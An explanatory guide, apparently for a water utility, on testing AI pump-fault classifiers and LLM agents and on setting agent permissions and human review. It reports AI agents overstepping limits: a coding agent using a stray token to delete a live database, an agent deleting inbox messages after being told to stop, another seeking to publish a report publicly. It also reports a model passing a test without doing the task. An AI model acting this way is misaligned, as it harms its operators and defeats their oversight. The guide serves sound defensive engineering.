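Suppose that in 10,000 pump-weeks, or 50 weeks of labels for 200 pumps, 2% of the pumps have a developing fault. The classifier catches 90% of the faults and correctly labels 95% of the healthy pumps as healthy.

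| | Fault developing | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Green light | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right 9,490 times, so its accuracy is 94.9% and the brochure's claim is correct. But only 180 of the 670 red lights, or 27%, indicate real faults. A system that always answered "healthy" would be 98% accurate and never detect a fault.

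Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, and because most pumps are healthy. The classifier is still far more useful than the system that always answers "healthy". A crew that follows the red lights finds one fault in every 3.7 inspections, compared with one in every 50 if it inspected pumps at random. The classifier is worth using if catching a fault early saves more than the cost of 3.7 inspections. A pump with a green light has about a 0.2% chance of a fault, compared with 2% for pumps overall.

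A planner who takes "95% accurate" to mean that 95% of red lights indicate a real fault will send a crew to strip down each flagged pump, and nearly three out of four of those pumps will have nothing wrong with them. If the planner knows that most red lights are false alarms, they can first send one technician to check the pump with a handheld meter.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common faults are, so a supplier's figure may not apply at the utility. In a supplier's test on 100 faulty pumps and 100 healthy ones, the same classifier would raise 90 real alarms and five false ones, and the supplier could report that 95% of alarms were real. At a utility where only 0.5% of pump-weeks have a fault, only about 8% of alarms would be real. The agencies advise owners to learn what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate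 of true positives.

Engineers can use the same arithmetic to decide which improvements are worth paying for. If the classifier caught 99% of faults instead of 90%, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 27% to 29%. If it cleared 99% of healthy pumps instead of 95%, false alarms would fall from 490 to 98, and 65% of alarms would be real. But the first improvement would catch 18 more faults, which may matter more to a utility whose failed pumps flood streets.

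### How many faults a test needs

A supplier might claim that its classifier misses fewer than 1% of faults because it missed none in testing. The strength of this evidence depends on how many faults the test included. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n faults without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

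because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is about −p. The result, often called the rule of three, is a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n faults without a miss would happen less than 5% of the time.

To show a miss rate below 1%, the supplier therefore needs about 300 faults without a miss. At a fault rate of 2%, that takes 15,000 pump-weeks, or 75 weeks at a utility with 200 pumps. Someone would also have to check the real condition of every pump, including those with green lights. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the supplier would then need roughly 470 faults.

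The 90% catch rate needs the same scrutiny. If the classifier caught 18 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. The "10,000 recordings" in a brochure could refer to either test, so the integrator should ask how many faults the test included.

A claim of zero failures should come with the number of trials. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. If the 0% came from 50 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as 6%, and if it came from 3,000, as high as 0.1%. The drop from 48% is large either way, but the difference between 6% and 0.1% matters to a buyer who plans to give an agent thousands of tasks. The buyer should also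 check that both models ran under the same conditions, because OpenAI specifies that Sol ran without its production safeguards.

### Repeated faults and changed conditions

The rule of three assumes that each case is a fresh chance to fail. Weekly pump labels are not, because a worn bearing stays worn. If a typical fault lasts four weeks before repair, 300 faulty pump-weeks contain only 75 separate faults, and a classifier that recognises one in its first week will probably recognise it in the next three. Statisticians have a rough correction for this, which replaces n with an effective number of cases:

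effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of records per fault, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same fault. If the classifier always gives the same answer for the same fault, ρ is 1 and the effective number is 75, so the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 120 and the bound is 2.5%. A test with 300 separate faults would take the utility nearly six years.

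Data from different pumps can be dependent in a similar way. If thirty examples of a fault all come from pumps of one design, at one station, with one type of sensor, they may show little more than that the classifier can recognise that fault in that design.

A changed plant causes a different problem, which more test cases of the same sort can't fix. Suppose the supplier's 300 faults all came from constant-speed pumps and the classifier caught every one. It could still miss 30% of faults in variable-speed pumps. If a quarter of the utility's faults occur in those pumps, the overall miss rate would be at least 7.5%, above the 1% limit that the test seemed to guarantee. Testing the 50 variable-speed pumps separately to the 1% standard would again take nearly six years, even if every faulty week counted as a new case.

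A single utility therefore can't prove a very low miss rate by testing alone. It can accept a looser bound, pool its results with other utilities, or keep a protection that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as the over-temperature trip.

### Testing on the utility's own pumps

Past failures are the easiest test cases to obtain. The integrator can run the classifier on stored sensor readings from the weeks before each known breakdown and count how many breakdowns it would have flagged in time. If it missed none of sixty separate failures, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 5%. The supplier must not have trained on these recordings, so the integrator should choose the test cases before sharing any data. Past breakdowns also leave out faults nobody noticed, and may come from pumps the utility has since replaced.

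The next step is to run the classifier without acting on its labels. The agencies recommend starting on infrastructure built for testing, then moving to realistic non-production systems, and testing in production only after that. At the utility, the crew could continue its monthly round with the handheld meter, with each technician recording the readings without seeing the classifier's labels. A year of rounds gives 2,400 readings, about 48 of which should show a fault at the 2% fault rate. If the classifier misses 10% of faults, the year's readings should expose about five misses.

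An integrator who cancels the monthly round because it duplicates the classifier's work can no longer run this test. Spot checks of green lights are a weak replacement. With 20 missed faults among 9,330 green lights, a crew opening ten random green-light pumps a week would find about one missed fault in 50 weeks. The meter has limits too, since a fault that both it and the classifier miss will look like a correct green light.

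An LLM agent needs a local test for the same reason. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that also ranks models on its own capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the index. Results on Epoch's tasks may not predict how well an agent writes work orders. The utility can follow the same method by choosing past jobs, having an experienced planner decide in advance what an acceptable order must contain, and running the agent on each job several times.

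### Checking a confidence score

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. A planner could use these scores to decide which pumps to inspect first, provided they mean something. To check them, the integrator groups outputs with similar scores and compares the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be right. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, use the standard version, which sorts scores into ten bands of equal width and calculates

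expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |share right in band k − average confidence in band k|

where nₖ is the number of outputs in band k and N is the total. Zero is perfect. A system that always claimed 100% confidence but was right 20% of the time would have an error of 0.8.

Suppose the classifier attaches to each red light its estimate of the chance that the pump is faulty, and the crew checks all 670.

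| Stated chance of a fault | Red lights | Real faults | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60% | 180 | 6 | 3% |
| About 80% | 130 | 10 | 8% |
| About 95% | 190 | 53 | 28% |
| About 99% | 170 | 111 | 65% |

The calibration error is 0.57, so the scores are wrong by 57 percentage points on average. Yet they could have been almost perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the pumps were faulty. Before anyone looks at the readings, the odds of a fault are 1 to 1 in that test set and 1 to 49 at the utility. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 in the test set, which become 19 to 49, or a 28% chance of a fault, at the utility.

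These scores are badly calibrated but discriminate well, because a higher score does mean a fault is more likely. A crew that inspected only the top group would find 111 of the 200 faults in 170 visits. The integrator can also correct the display to show 28% instead of 95%, but this works only if each group is large enough. With 190 red lights, the 28% is accurate to within about six percentage points. With three faults in only ten red lights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

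A score can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If the classifier gave every red light a 27% chance of being real, its calibration error would be almost zero, but the planner would still not know which pump to inspect first. The integrator therefore has to check calibration and discrimination separately.

### How people respond to good and bad scores

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports an experiment on how confidence scores affect decisions. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI system with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles, while unaided people in a pilot were right on about 26%.

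The researchers called the confidence calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. This pattern was reversed on seven puzzles, and confidence was medium on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice but by only 2 after miscalibrated advice.

Miscalibrated confidence scores did harm in two ways. When people started with the right answer and received wrong advice, they ended up wrong about one time in three if the advice came with high confidence, but about one time in eight if it came with low confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and received right advice, they corrected it about one time in seven if the advice came with low confidence, but about two times in three if it came with high confidence.

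The gap between 20 and 2 points overstates what a buyer can gain from better calibration. The experiment compared scores that always pointed the right way with scores that always pointed the wrong way, and real scores usually fall between the two. It also tested discrimination more than calibration as engineers would measure it. A score of 50% on every puzzle would have been perfectly calibrated, since the advice was right half the time, but it would not have helped anyone decide when to follow the advice. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

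The finding about low confidence may matter as much to the utility as the one about high confidence. If the classifier gives correct warnings low scores, planners may leave failing pumps running.

### Coding agents' estimates of their own success

An engineer can also ask an AI agent how likely its work is to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates with three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to software projects. After an agent wrote a change, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not the test results.

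| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Chance that a success got a higher estimate than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column measures discrimination, on which random guessing would score 50%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction reduced the calibration error to 0.01 by lowering the estimates, but it left their order unchanged. An engineer with the corrected estimates would know that about a third of the changes worked but still have little idea which ones.

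Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. Under the usual instructions, it gave 72% of failed changes an estimate of at least 70%. That share fell to 45% when the agent had to search for problems first. With Gemini and Claude, the new instructions also seemed to lower the estimates more for failures than for successes, but with only 100 tasks this could have been chance. Searching for bugs raised the cost per task from 23 to 52 cents.

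Agreement between models did not guard against error either. Before any code was written, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Engineers would recognise this as another common-cause failure.

Newer models have replaced all three, and the newer models' estimates may be better or worse. The study by Siddiq and colleagues came out later, in June 2026, but used mostly older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next). These models were also overconfident about their code. Their confidence was less reliable in realistic projects with many files than in short, self-contained programs, so a supplier's check on simple cases may make the estimates look more reliable than they are. A utility that wants to use an agent's estimates should collect them for a few hundred of its own tasks, using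 the model it plans to deploy, and group them as it would the classifier's scores.

### When evidence expires

Test results for the classifier go out of date when the plant drifts or the supplier changes the model. Results for LLM agents can also go out of date because the models improve. Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

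The trend is better established than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of ten hours might then have a true horizon of four hours or 23.

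Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For the AI systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

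An engineer should also check which success rate a time horizon is based on. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate but only about one hour for an 80% success rate.

Progress on checkable tasks may carry over only partly to tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's easier, more checkable ones. Models are also improving at some judgement tasks, though. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

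An old test can also become less trustworthy as models improve, because a stronger model may find ways to pass without doing the task that weaker models missed, as METR discovered with GPT-5.6 Sol. So the utility should repeat its local tests after every model update and every major change to the pumps, and on a fixed date even if nothing seems to have changed. It should retest the systems it rejected as well as those it uses.

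### What to put in the contract

The contract should require the supplier to disclose the product's AI features, where its models are hosted and any signs of improper advice, and should leave the operator in control of turning AI features off, as CISA and ASD's ACSC advise. Their December 2025 guidance also tells owners of industrial plants to demand the following from suppliers:

- an account of how the supplier has built AI into the product, including a software bill of materials (a list of its software components), and of where the models come from
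- a policy on the plant's data, covering storage, encryption, communications and whether the supplier may train on it
- an answer on whether the product can run on site, or without a constant connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud

The guidance also suggests asking for proof of regular security audits and checking whether the supplier's tests covered the operating systems and communication protocols the plant depends on. It advises owners to first consider whether an established technology without AI would meet the need.

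These demands mostly concern security and control, and none requires evidence of accuracy. The generator example has a similar gap. It sets numerical targets for downtime, maintenance costs and network traffic, but requires only that failure detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". A supplier could claim to meet both requirements with almost any classifier.

The utility's contract with the supplier could specify the highest acceptable miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the utility will use, and how many separate faults the supplier must test to support those rates. It could require separate results for constant-speed and variable-speed pumps. It could also give the utility the right to rerun its own past cases on an update before accepting it, and to keep the old version if the new one does worse.

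## Deciding what an AI agent may do without approval

An agent that passes every test the utility can run will still sometimes do the wrong thing, and the damage depends largely on its permissions. In several recent incidents, the people who gave an agent access misunderstood what that access allowed.

### Three incidents

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it had a problem with a credential. It searched for another, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage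 volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the data. This took nine seconds. The volume held both the live data and its backups.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disagrees in part. This token covered the whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Those narrower tokens limit where someone can act but not what they can do there, so even a narrower token for managing the live site's domains might have been able to delete the live data.

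PocketOS also had written safety rules for the agent, which the agent quoted when Crane asked it to explain itself. Its explanation is generated text, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had not used git. A colleague would probably have understood that the rule applied to databases too, but the agent applied it to databases only in its explanation, after the deletion. Crane concludes that the standing instructions developers give a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

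Engineers know this distinction from machine guards. A sign that tells people to keep the guard closed prevents some accidents, while an interlock cuts power to the motor whenever the guard opens. PocketOS relied on an instruction, which works like the sign, as if it were an interlock. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes another case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

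The third incident is disputed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays a Financial Times report of a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment.

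Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event affected only a cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. In further comments quoted by The Stack, Amazon said an engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon did not describe in its statement what Kiro did.

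Both accounts could be true, since a role can be too broad and an agent can make a bad choice with it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The permission would have allowed that, but an engineer may hold excessive permissions for years without using them. Abdelwahab points out that agents act faster than people, take more steps, and follow instructions less closely. An agent is therefore more likely to find and use a permission that nobody meant it to have. The engineer or the team here mistakenly believed that the role was narrower than it was.

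Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

### Listing and sorting the actions

To avoid these mistakes, the integrator can start by listing everything the agent could do. The list should be based on the agent's credentials, including any it could find on the same machine, rather than on its assigned task. PocketOS's agent was assigned a task in staging, but a token on disk let it delete live data.

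The next step is to sort the actions by whether the utility can undo them and how soon it would notice an error, since an undo feature helps only if someone notices in time. Railway's website already let users reverse a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway recovered PocketOS's data within days and has extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface. But a company that lost a database on Friday afternoon and didn't notice until Monday morning would still miss that window.

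The integrator then assigns each action one of three permission levels. With free action, the agent acts and the system keeps a record. With approval, a person has to agree each time. With a hard limit, a control outside the model blocks the action, regardless of what the agent outputs or who approves it.

| Action | Can the utility undo it? | When would an error show? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
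| Draft a work order | Yes | When the planner reads it | Free action |
| Send a work order to the crew | Yes, apart from the cost of the visit | When the crew opens the pump | Free action, if errors are rare and cheap |
| Close a work order | Yes, if someone notices | Perhaps not until the pump fails | Approval |
| Change a pump's speed within a tested range | Yes | Within minutes, from flow and pressure | Approval |
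| Stop a pump | It can restart the pump but not reverse a flood | Within minutes or hours | Approval, plus hard limits on when and how many |
| Raise the 90 °C trip setting | Yes, until a motor burns out | Perhaps not until a bearing overheats | Hard limit |
| Delete sensor history | Only from a separate backup | Perhaps months later | Hard limit |

Blocking one command may leave an agent another way to get the same result. If the agent can't stop pump 117 but can set its speed, it can set the speed to zero. Agents do look for such alternatives. In a case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems let users specify whether they are rejecting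 a single action or a whole approach. For a pump, the safest place for the limit is the pump's own controller, which can reject any speed below a minimum, whichever command is used.

### When approval is worth its cost

For actions between the obviously harmless and the obviously dangerous, the integrator can compare the cost of a review with the loss it might prevent:

expected loss per action = error rate × cost of an error

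Suppose that 0.5% of the agent's actions are wrong and that a review takes £3 of the planner's time. A wrong work order costs £400, mostly for a wasted visit. The expected loss per work order is 0.005 × £400 = £2, so a review would cost more than it could save even if the planner caught every error. Wrongly stopping a pump costs £50,000, so the expected loss per pump stop is 0.005 × £50,000 = £250, far more than the £3 review. At this error rate, a review that catches every error saves money when an error costs more than £600.

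The case for skipping review is much weaker than the case for requiring it. The classifier would raise about 700 red lights a year. If each led to one work order, skipping review would save the utility about £700 a year. If the true error rate were 0.75% instead of 0.5%, skipping review would save nothing.

Few utilities could tell those two rates apart. If the planner checked 400 orders and found two wrong, the measured rate would be 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06% to 1.8%. The expected loss per order could then be anywhere from 24 pence to about £7. An integrator who has not counted errors has no basis for the calculation and should keep the review until there are enough records to decide.

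An error rate also applies only to the kind of action it was measured on. PocketOS could have recorded a thousand routine tasks in staging without learning how often the agent would delete a live volume. Past errors predict even less under prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the action.

The rule also fails when nobody can set an upper limit on the loss. Suppose that one wrongly stopped pump in 1,000 floods an electrical substation and causes £100 million of damage. This adds 0.005 × 0.001 × £100 million = £500 to the expected loss, twice as much as all the ordinary floods. If the figure is one in 10,000, it adds only £50. The utility has no data to show which figure is right, so its estimate of the expected loss is mostly a guess about an event it has never seen.

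Errors that happen together can do far more damage than the same errors would do separately. A station with a standby pump can lose one pump without harm, but an agent that misreads one maintenance note might stop every pump there.

Hard limits can cap such losses. A controller could block commands to stop a second pump at the same station, or to stop any pump while the water level is high. A backup that the agent's credentials couldn't access would have limited PocketOS's loss to the data added since the last copy. Once the worst case is limited, the expected-loss rule becomes useful again for deciding whether the remaining actions need approval.

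### How often people approve

The calculation so far has assumed that the reviewer catches every error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the work plans it presents.

The 97% approval rate shows that most prompts interrupt people without changing what happens. It doesn't show whether users were careless or whether the requests were safe. If 3% of the requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who rejected 3% at random. The plan figure suggests that users are willing to object to an agent, though a plan is easier to judge than a command, and users may reject a plan only because they want something different.

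To test whether people catch bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing a pump stop would prevent only £34 of the £250 expected loss. That would still justify the review's £3 cost, but £216 of the loss would remain, so approval would be a poor substitute for a hard limit. Review often isn't worthwhile for actions whose errors cost less, because at the 0.5% error rate, an error would have to cost more than about £4,400, rather than £600, to justify a £3 review.

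A maintenance planner might well do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these figures, because it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The check did much better than the testers, but Simon Willison, who writes about software, points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

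As people gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it act without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

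That may be right, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time or prevented harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections. Those who stayed for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Interrupting also can't help with a deletion that takes nine seconds. Watching the agent suits actions an operator can reverse, such as a small change in pump speed.

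*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. A planner who reads every draft work order closely may therefore still approve the agent's requests to run commands or open files without close review.

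Developers who knew about the risks also reported being less careful. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers of safety-critical systems also did so more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These findings are based on self-reports, and the sample was not representative. Heavy users of agents may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap between developers who knew of problems and those who didn't remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Telling the utility's staff about PocketOS is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them read prompts more closely.

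Approval prompts often give a reviewer little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Similarly, a planner can't judge a request to write 0 to register 40117, but could easily judge it if the prompt showed that this would stop pump 117 while its standby is out for repair.

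Yan tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They later approved 67% of the agent's requests to act outside the task, while people who had to decide on every action approved 40%.

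The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people who had written rules saw only the requests that their rules sent back to them. Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, all 31 people whom the agent asked let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. But the "never" rules blocked all 31 out-of-task actions they covered. If the utility would never want an action, an integrator who chooses "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when someone may be busy or tired.

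### Active control and fallback in a plant

For plants, the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is stricter than the expected-loss rule. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and because an AI system may respond too slowly for the process. They also state that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Under this guidance, the utility should rely on the over-temperature trip, rather than the agent, to determine whether a hot bearing can keep running, even if the agent's measured error rate is low.

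The guidance is voluntary and gives no error rates or time limits. It relies heavily on a human in the loop but doesn't explain how an owner would show that this person catches problems. Given the approval figures, its advice on equipment and fallback may be more dependable. Where AI changes control logic, it suggests bringing in a person based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state. It favors sending data out of the plant network for the AI to use rather than giving the AI standing access to that network.

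Owners should also have a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for using it. The utility's pumps presumably already have such automation, with level sensors that start a pump when the water rises and stop it when the water falls. If the agent ever adjusts pump speeds, this level control should stay active. The controller could ignore the agent whenever a requested speed is out of range or the water level passes a set mark, and return to its own settings if the agent stops responding.

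Those triggers would catch a sudden failure but not a gradual loss of accuracy. To catch that too, the utility could restrict the agent to drafting again if crews report three or more wrong work orders in a batch of 100. At an error rate of 0.5%, about 1.4% of batches would reach that threshold by chance. If the rate rose to 5%, about 88% would. The utility can choose a lower threshold if it accepts more false alarms.

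A fallback also needs equipment that still works and people who can still run it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and advise owners to make ways of bypassing or replacing the AI part of their safety and incident procedures. The utility could switch the agent off for a day every few months, at a time when a mistake would do little harm, and have the crew run the pumps without it.

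Finally, the agencies advise owners to log the AI's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If the utility's agent works under an engineer's account, the log won't show which of them stopped a pump, and nobody will be able to count the agent's errors when deciding whether to give it more freedom. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

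## Designing a human check that catches errors

If a planner has to approve each work order, the utility's protection depends on how many wrong orders the planner catches:

share of orders sent out wrong = share of drafts that are wrong × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose 5% of the agent's drafts are wrong and the planner catches 60% of those, so 2% of all orders go out wrong. The supplier then improves the agent until only 1% of its drafts are wrong. The planner now rarely sees an error, checks less closely and catches only 20%, so 0.8% of orders go out wrong. The agent's error rate has fallen by 80%, but the share of wrong orders reaching the crew has fallen by only 60%.

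These catch rates are illustrative. The table applies them to 700 work orders a year, with each review costing £3 of the planner's time.

| | Older agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 35 | 7 |
| Wrong drafts the planner catches | 21 | 1.4 |
| Wrong orders the crew receives | 14 | 5.6 |
| Cost of review per error caught | £100 | £1,500 |

If a wrong order costs the utility £400, the review is well worth its cost with the older agent but costs more than it saves with the improved one. Even if the planner still caught 60% of the improved agent's errors, each error caught would cost £500.

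A small improvement in the agent could make the results worse if reviewers caught a smaller share of its errors. If the agent's error rate fell from 5% to 3% while the share of errors caught fell from 60% to 20%, the share of orders going out wrong would rise from 2% to 2.4%.

### Measured catch rates

Researchers can measure a catch rate by planting errors and counting how many reviewers find. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro et al. (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians mishandled each error, which implies a catch rate of 25–35%. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited,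 yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check clinical notes, cites two more measurements, by Bedi et al. and Shen et al.

| Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
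|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians (Biro et al.) | Inaccuracies and omissions in draft replies | 25–35% |
| Education experts (*EduPanel*) | Wrong ratings of teaching videos | 44% |
| Clinicians (Bedi et al.) | Omissions, with the source document to hand | 50% |
| Radiologists (Shen et al.) | Missing words that a reader could notice from the text alone | 42–92%, average 62% |

A catch rate of 60% is therefore optimistic for most reviews. None of these figures shows how the rate changes as errors become rarer, so the fall from 60% to 20% remains an assumption. Errors were common in at least two of the tests, appearing in 22% of the physicians' drafts and about 25% of the video ratings. Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command among many harmless prompts, and together they caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but their task was too different for a direct comparison.

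The experts who rated videos also objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. A planner with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would be right in about one objection in five if 5% of the drafts were wrong, and in one in 23 if 1% were wrong. A planner whose objections are nearly always mistaken may well stop making them.

Larger errors are also easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. At the utility, a planner is more likely to notice an order for the wrong station than one that schedules a repair two weeks too late.

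### How much checking is worth doing

A reviewer who checks less as the AI improves is not necessarily careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on each draft to keep the total cost in time as low as possible. The model assumes that a draft contains at most one important error and that a reviewer who checks for V minutes misses it with probability e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Fixing an error before the draft goes out takes R minutes, while dealing with it afterwards costs c minutes. If a share q of drafts is wrong, another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The reviewer should therefore stop when

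q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R) / κ = 1, or q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side of the second equation is the share of drafts that go out wrong. The right side doesn't contain q, so this share does not depend on how good the AI is.

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The reviewer should then let errors through in about 0.85% of drafts. If 5% of drafts are wrong, this means checking each for nearly nine minutes and catching 83% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, it means checking each for 50 seconds and catching 15%. The more accurate AI saves eight minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors get through. The final work improves only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and by then checking is no longer worthwhile.

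Making errors easier to find reduces the number that get through. If the reviewer needed 2.5 minutes to find an error instead of five, the share would halve to about 0.42%. With 5% of drafts wrong, the reviewer would also finish each draft in about six minutes instead of nine.

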